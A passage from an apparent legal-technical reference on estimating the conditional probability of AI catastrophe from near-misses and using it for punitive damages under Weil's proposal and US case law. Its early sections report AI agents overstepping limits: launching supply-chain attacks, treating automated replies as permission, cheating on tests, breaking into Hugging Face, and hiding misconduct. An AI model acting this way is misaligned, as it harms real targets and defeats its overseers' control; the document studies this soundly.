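When AISI changed the prompt to restrict the agent explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An investigator replaying an incident would therefore need the exact wording of the original prompt and any automated replies.

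Whether an attack succeeds in this simulation also depends on the simulated developers, who are played by a language model. If that model is easier to fool than a real maintainer, 29.2 percent overestimates how often an attack would succeed, though it could still be a fair estimate of how often Astra attempts one. An event tree should therefore have separate branches for the attempt and the maintainer's response.

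### One model, several rates

AISI and OpenAI have both counted how often models exceed their limits. The results differ widely even for the same model:

| Test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% | – |
| AISI's July runs | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% | – |
| AISI's September simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
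| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | A flag of severity three or higher | 0.13% | 0.06% |

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the cheating rate, which covers any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to achieve its goal. The automated monitor that looked for cheating attempts may have missed some, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

The models rank in opposite orders in the last two rows. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than Sol did on tasks from inside the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in those 54,218 tasks.

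Both results may be correct, since OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work while AISI set hacking tasks with the filters off. But in a dispute, a developer would prefer the coding tasks and its opponent would prefer the hacking tasks, much as each side could choose its own definition of a close approach at Reagan National. There is less choice in a replay, because the test should match what the agent was doing when the incident began.

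### Forecasting what no test has shown

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes estimating its probability from behaviour that is slightly less rare. The method starts with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. A query that got a harmless answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. Likewise, in precursor analysis, a harmless outcome doesn't make c zero.

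The method has three steps. Researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Then they fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here n shows how rare a query is, so n = 1,000 refers to the most dangerous query in a thousand. Extending the line gives a forecast for the most dangerous query in a hundred thousand.

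As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line it shrinks by another quarter for every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 (measured) |
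| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method they used for comparison was too low 72 percent of the time. But the average error of the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off.

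The forecasts rest on only ten values and assume that later queries are of the same kind as the test queries. For a long agent run, researchers can't directly compute the probability of one harmful answer, so they would have to repeat the whole run many times for each starting point. The method also estimates how bad the worst of many future situations will be, whereas c concerns one situation that has already occurred, so that situation's elicitation probability is more useful for c than the extrapolation.

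*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the reactor engineers' approach to AI systems. Assessors work through the features of a system that could cause harm, trace the path from each to its effects on society, and sort the likelihood and severity of the harm into bands. This could help investigators build the list of accident paths, which does not yet exist for AI. But the bands, like the NRC's colours, are too coarse for setting an award in proportion to the probability.

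The nonprofit SaferAI combines benchmark results with expert elicitation. In a 2025 pilot, experts estimated probabilities of harm from models' results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. They had to judge what a test score implies about real attacks, much as experts had to estimate the width of the cavity at Davis-Besse. But such benchmarks measure whether a model can carry out an attack when asked, not how often it attacks without being asked, which is the branch that AISI's runs address.

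### Would the rate have been the same in a real incident?

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, from December 2026, warns that results with the classifiers off don't reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. The rates measured this way would probably be too high for an incident in a public product. But OpenAI had switched its safeguards off before the Hugging Face break-in, so a test without them matches that incident better.

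AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave better because it thinks it is being graded. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It had done the same in July, when the people were real. A replay in which the model makes this reasoning error may therefore reproduce the incident quite faithfully. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found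 similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to suspect a simulation. Their replays can't show how often Mythos 5 would attack if it didn't suspect one. AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic has also analysed the incident.

Rates also change from one model to the next. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes out of twelve show only that the true rate is above about 78 percent. Some rates fall instead. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training Sol, but in 0.27 percent for Astra.

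A replay therefore needs the exact version involved in the incident, which usually only the developer has. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. It also cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their September models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published.

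## Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near-misses: which probability it needs

A court that accepted an estimate of c, the conditional probability of catastrophe, would still need a rule for converting it into damages. Gabriel Weil's proposal for AI developers includes a rule for calculating damages, but that rule uses a different probability.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. Compensatory damages repay people for the harm they suffered, so they deter a developer only from harm it could afford to pay for. If a million people died, the award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any insurance policy, and after human extinction no lawsuit would be possible. Weil therefore proposes awarding punitive damages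 for these risks earlier, when a related failure has caused a harm small enough for a court to deal with.

In Weil's standard example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and they fall ill. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supposes that 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and that the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

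Someone has to set the threshold above which harm is uninsurable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper assumes $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers prove they can insure more. If a developer can buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages cover any harm up to that amount, and only larger harms count towards the punitive award.

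### The formula and its inputs

Weil's formula for the punitive damages of one plaintiff is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct |
| C_P | This plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| C_T | Total compensable harm expected from the conduct |
| E_P | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury |
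| E_A | Average elasticity over all the compensable harms |

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.

Suppose the clinical trial has only two victims with equal compensatory damages. The system deceived one of them (elasticity 1) and gave the other a wrong dose through a clerical error (elasticity 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deceived victim receives $2 billion × 0.5 × 1/0.6 = $1.67 billion and the other receives $0.33 billion. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the victim whose injury is more closely related to the catastrophic risk.

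To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators examine one path to catastrophe at a time. They would use some tests to estimate the probability that the system could follow the path, and others to estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. Multiplying these two probabilities by the harm the path would cause, then adding the results for all the paths examined, gives a lower bound for N, because the evaluators will have missed some paths. Weil would also consider signs of danger that aren't specific to one path, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down.

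The least likely catastrophe can account for most of the sum. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000, so about 99 percent of N comes from the extinction risk, whose probability is harder to estimate. At $10 million a life, a value that US regulators use, N would be $81 billion.

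C_T also causes difficulty because Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm that the system has actually done. These differ if the failure wasn't certain to happen. Suppose the trial had a 10 percent chance of going wrong. If C_T is the actual $10 million, the developer pays $2 billion one time in ten, or $200 million on average, which is a tenth of N. If C_T is instead the harm expected at deployment, it is $1 million (0.1 × $10 million), so each participant's award rises to $200 million and the total to $20 billion. The average payment is then $2 billion, as Weil intends.

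### Prior risk and the risk of one incident

N depends on the prior risk, the probability of catastrophe judged before any incident. Weil wants the estimate that a reasonable developer would have made when it decided to train or deploy the system. Evaluators may use the later failure to choose which paths to study, but in his paper he says they should not treat it as a reason to raise the probabilities of those paths. In the AXRP interview he allows some updating, since a failure can reveal what the developer should have known.

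The prior risk is related to c as follows:

prior risk = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ + risk of catastrophes with no recognizable incident beforehand

Here pᵢ is the probability that an incident of type i arises, and cᵢ is the probability that it then becomes a catastrophe. At the invented plant with a pump and a second water supply, p for a pipe break with a failed pump is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, and c is 0.05. The plant's prior risk for a year is therefore 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

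The value of c is fifty times the prior risk because such incidents are rare. If a court charged the plant 0.001 times the harm after each near-miss, the plant would pay for only about 2 percent of the risk it created. Charging 0.05 times the harm every year, whether or not an incident occurred, would make the plant pay fifty times too much.

The two approaches differ more in the case of the clinical trial. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, interviewer Nathan Labenz asks Weil what the trial was a near-miss for. Weil replies that it depends on the system's capabilities, since a system with only basic abilities may not have posed much risk, while a highly capable one with more ambitious goals might have done far more damage.

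That is a reasonable answer about the system, but it doesn't identify a path from deceiving these patients to a catastrophe. The deception mainly shows that the system was dangerous to deploy, whereas a broken pump brings a reactor closer to core damage. An event tree starting from the trial might give a value of c close to zero, even if the prior risk was 0.2 percent. Under Weil's formula, a court can award punitive damages for a failure that only reveals a danger, but precursor analysis gives a probability only if the failure is part of a path to the defined catastrophe.

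The break-in at Hugging Face suits precursor analysis better, since the agents had access they could have used to do more harm. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil proposes that courts consider punitive damages in such cases, scaled to the uninsurable risk. He concedes that this risk may have been small because the agents were trying only to get the test answers, but he calls their narrow goals the only barrier that held. A precursor analyst would also count Hugging Face's eventual lockout of the agents as a barrier that held.

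### What to charge for one near-miss

Weil doesn't give a charge based on c. The derivation here is this reference's own.

Suppose incidents of one type arise with probability p. Each becomes a catastrophe of harm H with probability c and otherwise ends as a near-miss. Nobody can collect after a catastrophe, so the developer pays a charge, D, only after a near-miss:

expected harm = p × c × H

expected payment = p × (1 − c) × D

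The two are equal when

D = H × c / (1 − c)

The probability p cancels out, so the court doesn't need to know how often such incidents occur. This is a considerable advantage when a new AI system has no operating record. Dividing by 1 − c slightly increases the damages for each near-miss to cover the catastrophes after which nobody could collect.

In the interview with Labenz, Weil gives an example that can serve as a check. A $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and at most $1 trillion is insurable. He says warning shots, his term for near-misses that a court can charge for, would need a probability of 1 percent. The total probability of a catastrophe or a warning shot is then 0.011, so c is 0.001/0.011, or 1/11. The charge is $10 trillion × (1/11)/(10/11) = $1 trillion, which is the insurable maximum.

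The NRC's ratings for Davis-Besse (0.006) and the Browns Ferry fire (0.4) show how the charge changes with c. The $1 trillion figure for harm is invented and isn't an estimate for either plant.

| Value of c | H × c | Charge, H × c/(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | $6.00 billion | $6.04 billion |
| 0.4 | $400 billion | $667 billion |

The correction is too small to matter at a probability of 0.006, but it adds two-thirds to the charge at 0.4. The charge at 0.4 is therefore 110 times the charge at 0.006, although the probability is only 67 times as high.

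Errors also matter more when c is high. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the charge by half, from $667 billion to $1 trillion. The industry's own estimate of c for the Browns Ferry fire was about 0.0035, which would give a charge of $3.5 billion instead of $667 billion.

A developer with a $10 billion policy could pay the charge for 0.006 but not the one for 0.4. In general, if M is the most that anyone could collect, the full charge is payable only when

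(1 − c)/c ≥ H/M

The left side is the number of near-misses per catastrophe. Weil states the same condition in *Your AI Breaks It?*, where he writes that with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. He considers ten per catastrophe too few for the most extreme risks. For a $1 trillion harm and a $10 billion policy, c can't exceed about 0.01, so developers are least able to pay for the incidents that came closest to disaster.

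### Where the charge goes wrong

The derivation assumes that every catastrophe begins as an incident that might have ended as a near-miss. If 60 percent of the prior risk comes from catastrophes that give no warning, the developer pays for only the other 40 percent. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible harm and get away with it. Weil answered that a system might reveal itself early because it had short-term goals, or might attempt a takeover and fail. He added that developers need only expect a high probability of one such case per system, not a long series.

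But Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. He told Labenz that in such cases a regulator should be able to ask a court to block a system, though he thought this power would be politically hard to get. He would also want regulators to have this power over a system with a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, because that risk is too large to charge for, even indirectly.

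Near-misses that stay hidden reduce the payments too. If courts charge for only a fraction r of them, the charge has to rise to

D = H × c / ((1 − c) × r)

If one near-miss in four reaches a judgment, the $6 billion charge becomes $24 billion. Weil cites Polinsky and Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, who argue that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, though he concedes that courts haven't adopted this argument. Estimating r is hard because nobody can count incidents that remain secret. If a developer conceals more of its incidents than the court assumes, it still pays too little.

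Even a public near-miss may not lead to a damages claim. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face wanted AI companies held accountable but said his company would not take legal action for now.

Courts could also charge too much by counting one path at several stages, the same double counting that inflates a sum of precursor probabilities. Suppose core damage at the invented plant would cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A court that charged for pipe breaks with a failed pump at c = 0.05, and also for those with a working pump at c = 0.005, would collect $19 million a year on average. It can avoid this by choosing one stage in advance and charging either for every pipe break at c = 0.005 or only for those with a failed pump at c = 0.05.

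Weil's formula is less prone to this error because it divides a fixed N among the plaintiffs. He also considers a case where one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. Plaintiffs could sue all three but could not collect more than the full damages, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves.

A harder problem is that developers might prevent near-misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that out of 1,000 incidents, 6 would become catastrophes and 994 would be near-misses. The developer then trains its system to avoid the failures behind 900 of the near-misses, but all 6 catastrophes remain. If the court keeps using c = 0.006, total payments fall by about 90 percent.

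If the court recalculates c as 6/100, the charge for each remaining near-miss rises enough to restore the original total. Weil similarly says of his own formula that reducing the compensable harm alone doesn't reduce the expected punitive damages unless the developer eliminates that harm completely. He also relies on the elasticities to direct the largest awards to harms whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely. He still thinks the suppression of warnings could make the proposal fail, and an accurate c doesn't help once there are no near-misses left to charge for.

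### Whether a court could estimate the link

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the link ad hoc. Their estimates would vary widely and leave out much of the available information. A developer facing unpredictable awards might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Trout also thinks the proposal may violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause, and better estimates wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

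Weil answers such doubts by arguing that every way of governing AI risk depends on these estimates, at least implicitly. Regulators need some idea of how large the risk is to decide how strict to be, and philanthropists need one to decide what to fund. A jury has the advantage of judging one particular system after it has failed. Experts for both sides can test the system again, and they can learn something about how risky it was from the way it failed.

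This is a good reply to the claim that regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator often needs much less precision than a court. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 1 in 50,000, so a regulator would make the same decision whether it estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. A punitive award would be about ten times larger under the higher estimate.

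Weil also told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate, provided their awards roughly follow the risk and aren't systematically too high or too low. Awards could be systematically too high even if juries were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate c. Suppose c is 0.006, and juries are equally likely to estimate it ten times too high or ten times too low. For a $1 trillion harm, the awards would be $63.8 billion or $0.6 billion. Their average is $32 billion, more than five times the correct $6 billion. If the developer could pay at most $10 billion, the average payment would be $5.3 billion, slightly less than it should be. The limit on what developers can pay could therefore hide a large bias in what juries award.

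Trout would replace the awards with a compulsory government indemnity scheme, in which developers pay a fee for each training run. In a regular survey, experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest, but it can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

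The survey asks for the prior risk, so the scheme can cover catastrophes that come without warning. Weil had already objected to taxes based on a model's size, because they would treat careful and careless developers alike. A fee based on computing power would have the same weakness unless the survey also accounted for differences in developers' precautions.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, in which punitive damages rise with the number of danger signs from a checklist that an incident shows. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs, such as whether a system was improving itself, can't be judged with a yes or no. He would accept a fixed formula in legislation if juries could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think the technical work makes this possible yet.

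## From TXO to Rule 702: what a US court could do with the number

US courts already let juries consider harm that a defendant could have caused but didn't. The leading case concerns an oil and gas lease in West Virginia. TXO, a large energy company, had agreed to pay Alliance Resources 22 percent of the revenue from a tract of land. To force down the royalties, TXO then bought a worthless deed to the same land for $6,000 and sued over who owned the drilling rights. Alliance won, and the jury awarded it $19,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

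The US Supreme Court upheld the $10 million award in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). Justice Stevens, writing for three of the nine justices, compared the award with what the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked. Their lawyers put that loss at $5 million to $8.3 million. Stevens thought these figures might be exaggerated, but he would have accepted the award even if the loss was only $1 million, a ratio of ten to one.

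Stevens in effect set c, the conditional probability of catastrophe, to 1. He made no deduction for the chance that TXO's scheme would fail, although the state's highest court had called its lawsuit frivolous. If the scheme had a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected loss on the $1 million estimate was $100,000, and the $10 million award was a hundred times that.

Justice Kennedy voted to uphold the award because TXO had acted with malice, and he warned that a case of negligence or strict liability (liability without fault) might be different. That matters for AI developers, who are more likely to be careless than malicious. Justice O'Connor dissented, but she agreed that potential harm can count in principle. She cited a 1766 English case in which a man ordered two drummers to flog the plaintiff and the drummers went easy on him. The court allowed large damages because the plaintiff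 owed the lighter flogging to the drummers, not the defendant. A precursor analyst would treat the drummers' leniency as a barrier that happened to hold.

O'Connor objected to the lack of evidence about the potential loss. No witness had given the jury a figure for it, the judge's instructions didn't mention it, and the victims' lawyers produced their estimate only for the Supreme Court. A plaintiff who wants to rely on a near-miss should therefore have an expert give the jury an estimate.

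### What counts as potential harm

In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down a punitive damages award of $2 million, 500 times the buyer's loss, over a repainted car that BMW had sold as new. The Court used three guideposts: how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of the award to the harm, and the legal penalties for similar conduct. In considering the ratio, it included the "harm likely to result" from the conduct as well as the actual harm, but it found that BMW had threatened no further harm.

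A developer could argue from the word "likely" that a catastrophe with a c of 0.006 perhaps shouldn't count at all, because it was never likely in the ordinary sense. The plaintiff would cite *TXO*, where Stevens counted an unlikely loss in full. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer's reading puts the potential harm at zero and the plaintiff's puts it at $1 trillion, while multiplying by c gives $6 billion. None of these decisions requires a court to multiply, but an expert could offer the $6 billion figure as a reasonable middle course.

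*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made large ratios of punitive to compensatory damages harder to defend. A Utah jury had awarded a couple $145 million in punitive damages against their insurer, and their compensatory damages were $1 million. The Supreme Court reversed, and observed that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Due Process Clause. It allowed for exceptions, such as when an outrageous act causes little economic loss.

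The Utah court had also defended the award by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one in every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court answered that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. By the same reasoning, a court might refuse to raise the charge to make up for near-misses that stay hidden. *BMW* could still support an increase, since it allows a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages when an injury is hard to detect.

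### Harm to people outside the courtroom

The biggest obstacle is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't parties to the case. It added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier decisions was potential harm to the plaintiff.

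Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit. Suppose a near-miss could have killed a million people, including the plaintiff. At $10 million a life, the total harm is $10 trillion, and with a c of 0.006 the charge that makes the developer pay for the risk is about $60 billion. The plaintiff's own potential harm is $10 million. Even without a discount for likelihood, nine times that is $90 million, or 0.15 percent of the charge. Weil's formula, which charges for the expected harm to everyone, directly conflicts with this rule. Trout thinks adopting the formula would need a major shift in doctrine across all of tort law. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, describes his prescriptions as much more controversial than his account of existing law.

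A plaintiff could try to use the public danger as evidence of blame. *Philip Morris* lets a jury consider grave risk to the public when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, even if nobody else was hurt. An estimate of c would be relevant for that purpose. But the jury couldn't multiply it by the harm to the public and award the result, and the ratio would still limit the total.

Another argument is that the Court's reasons apply less to an averted catastrophe. In both *State Farm* and *Philip Morris*, the Court worried that the defendant might pay twice if other victims brought their own suits, but an averted catastrophe leaves no other victims to sue. The Court also worried that juries would have to guess how many strangers the defendant had hurt and how badly, and a careful published analysis would reduce the guessing. This is a respectable argument for distinguishing the case, but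 a lower court would have to overcome the Court's plain statement about whose harm counts.

The plaintiff could also bring a class action on behalf of everyone endangered. *Philip Morris* excludes only harm to people who are neither parties nor represented by them, so a class action would bring the potential harm to everyone in the class into the case. In federal court, however, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) prevents people from claiming damages merely because they faced a risk that never materialized.

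The obstacle is smallest when the plaintiff was also the main target. If Hugging Face sued over the July break-in, it would be suing as the owner of the servers that the agents could have wiped. A potential loss of $100 million would count in full under Stevens's approach, while multiplying it by the illustrative middle c of 0.0015 would reduce it to $150,000. The parties would then mostly dispute how likely the loss was.

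A legislature can't change the Due Process Clause, but it can replace the private award with a civil penalty paid to the state. The penalty could reflect danger to the whole public, and the statute would give developers the warning that the Court found missing in *BMW*. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would still limit the penalty, and a developer would certainly use it to challenge a fine of billions for an incident that hurt nobody. Weil has combined punitive damages with other measures. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which he planned to outline strict liability and compulsory insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

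The Price-Anderson Act, a precedent from nuclear law, requires reactor operators to carry insurance but bars punitive damages against operators whom the government has to indemnify for the accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a related scheme for AI, with limited but strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A court would need something like c to decide what "easily" means, although it would only have to decide whether the event was above or below a threshold.

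### The test for expert evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. Since an amendment took effect on 1 December 2023, the side offering an expert has had to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The committee that drafted the amendment thought too many judges had left juries to decide whether the facts or data were sufficient and whether the methods had been reliably applied.

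The "more likely than not" standard applies to Rule 702's conditions for admitting expert testimony, not to the catastrophe itself, so an expert may testify that c is 0.006 if the method behind the figure is sound.

Judges often assess reliability using the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method is testable, its known or potential error rate, peer review, and general acceptance among specialists. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this flexible test to engineers and other experts who rely on experience. Some state courts still look mainly at general acceptance.

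| Factor | NRC analysis | Aviation barrier score | AI event tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Good for pumps and valves, weak for the final probability | ICAO cites no test of whether raters agree | Possible for steps that investigators can replay |
| Error rate | A range from changed inputs, but no measured rate | None | Measurable for replayed steps only |
| Peer review | A second analyst, managers and the licensee | None since 2010, according to ICAO | Little so far |
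| General acceptance | Wide among reactor engineers | Wide as a way to rank events | No agreed list of accident paths |

A judge would probably admit most of an NRC analysis like the one for Davis-Besse. The event tree, the equipment failure rates and the laboratory tests of the pumps have good support. The 0.2 chance of a blocked sump would be easier to challenge, because the analysts took the middle of two estimates without data to support that choice. The defendant would cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), which lets judges exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. The plaintiff would reply that engineers use such estimates in their ordinary work, and that the NRC made this one before any lawsuit depended on it. An expert who presented the whole range, from 0.002 to 0.04, would be less likely to have the testimony excluded than one who insisted on 0.006.

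The defendant could also challenge the purpose for which the number is used, since under *Daubert* a method that is valid for one purpose isn't automatically valid for another. The 1983 reviewers of the first precursor study thought its figures were good enough to rank events but not to estimate the actual chance of core damage, and an award proportional to c requires an estimate of the actual chance of catastrophe. The plaintiff could attack a low estimate with the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, which criticizes risk models for neglecting design errors and ageing equipment.

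The opposing side could still dispute an estimate admitted under Rule 702. If two qualified experts disagree over how fast steel corrodes, as those at Davis-Besse did, the judge may admit testimony from both and let the jury decide between them.

An aviation expert could probably explain which barriers failed in a near-collision and which remained. *Kumho* allows this kind of experience-based testimony, and airlines use the same categories every day. The score itself would be much harder to admit as a basis for damages, because it isn't a probability and reasonable raters can disagree widely about the same event. The defendant would object that the number makes a personal judgement look more precise than it is. The plaintiff's best reply is that the score shows only that the event was serious, which supports blame but not an amount of damages.

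A judge would probably assess the parts of an AI event tree separately. Logs showing what the agents did are ordinary evidence once someone has authenticated them. A rate estimated from repeated runs of the same model version, reported with its confidence interval, fits the *Daubert* factors better than many of the NRC's inputs do. The defence would object that the model may have detected the simulation, and the judge could reasonably leave that objection to cross-examination.

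A judge would be more likely to exclude estimates for the steps that nobody has measured. In the illustration for the Hugging Face break-in, the chance that escaped agents go on to cause mass casualties ran from 0.0001 to 0.1, and no data supported either end. Before 2023 a plaintiff might have persuaded a judge to let the jury decide how much weight to give such a range, but that is harder now. The judge could still let a security engineer estimate how often companies stop a break-in before data is destroyed, because engineers have seen many break-ins. The jury might then hear sound probabilities for several separate steps but no probability for the whole sequence.

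Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude even a reliable figure if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A small probability multiplied by a trillion dollars is open to that objection.

### Judges who have read reactor risk figures

Courts have considered probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) mainly in challenges to reactor licences. In the D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), a citizens' group argued that emergency plans for the Diablo Canyon plant in California should allow for earthquakes. The court ruled against the group five to four. The majority put the chance of an earthquake in any year at 1 in 50, and the chance of an earthquake and a nuclear accident in the same week during the plant's life at 1 in 6.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Didn’t Need Diablo Quake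 Hearing, Court Says*.

The second figure can be reconstructed. Over an assumed life of 40 years, 0.8 earthquakes are expected. If accidents are independent of earthquakes and have a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of one in a given week is 1 in 5.2 million:

0.8 × 1/5,200,000 = 1/6,500,000

The weak point is the assumption that the earthquake and the accident are independent, since an earthquake could itself cause the accident. An opposing expert in a damages trial would have challenged that assumption first. But the court's ruling didn't depend on the arithmetic. According to the Associated Press' *Court Upholds NRC on Diablo Canyon Plant* (1986), the majority deferred to the NRC's reading of its own emergency planning rule.

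The Third Circuit (1989) was less deferential in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a case about a plant near Philadelphia. It ruled that the NRC had wrongly failed to consider design changes that could reduce the harm from a severe accident. NRC staff then used the plant's own PRA to estimate how much risk each change would remove. But according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court also concluded that risk assessment could not meaningfully measure the risk of sabotage, and that the NRC could reasonably stop counting economic losses one year after an accident because later losses were too uncertain.

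The plaintiff in an AI case would prefer a later decision, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, because sabotage is the reactor risk closest to an AI agent that looks for a way round each barrier. Judge Thomas (2006) held that the NRC could not ignore the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on spent fuel merely because it couldn't put a number on the probability. The agency could still study likely methods of attack and their effects. Under that approach, a court can take a danger seriously without a figure for c, but it then has no figure from which to calculate damages.

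These decisions don't show that a PRA would pass Rule 702, because a court reviewing a regulator asks whether the regulator acted reasonably. According to *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, compliance with NRC rules creates a presumption of safety that challengers have to overcome. Licensing hearings also have looser evidence rules than jury trials. At a hearing for the Byron plant, Hillman, Wohl and Newberry (1983) testified for the NRC that the methods of WASH-1400 were sound for the purposes the staff had used them for, but a damages court would have to decide whether they were sound for a new purpose.

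No US court is known to have set damages from a precursor probability, and no court in a leading tort case has admitted or excluded PRA for that purpose. Trial judges' rulings on experts often go unpublished, so an obscure example may exist. The best-known punitive award in the nuclear industry, $10 million against Kerr-McGee over Karen Silkwood's exposure to plutonium, was for contamination that had occurred rather than for a near-miss.

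### Getting hold of the evidence

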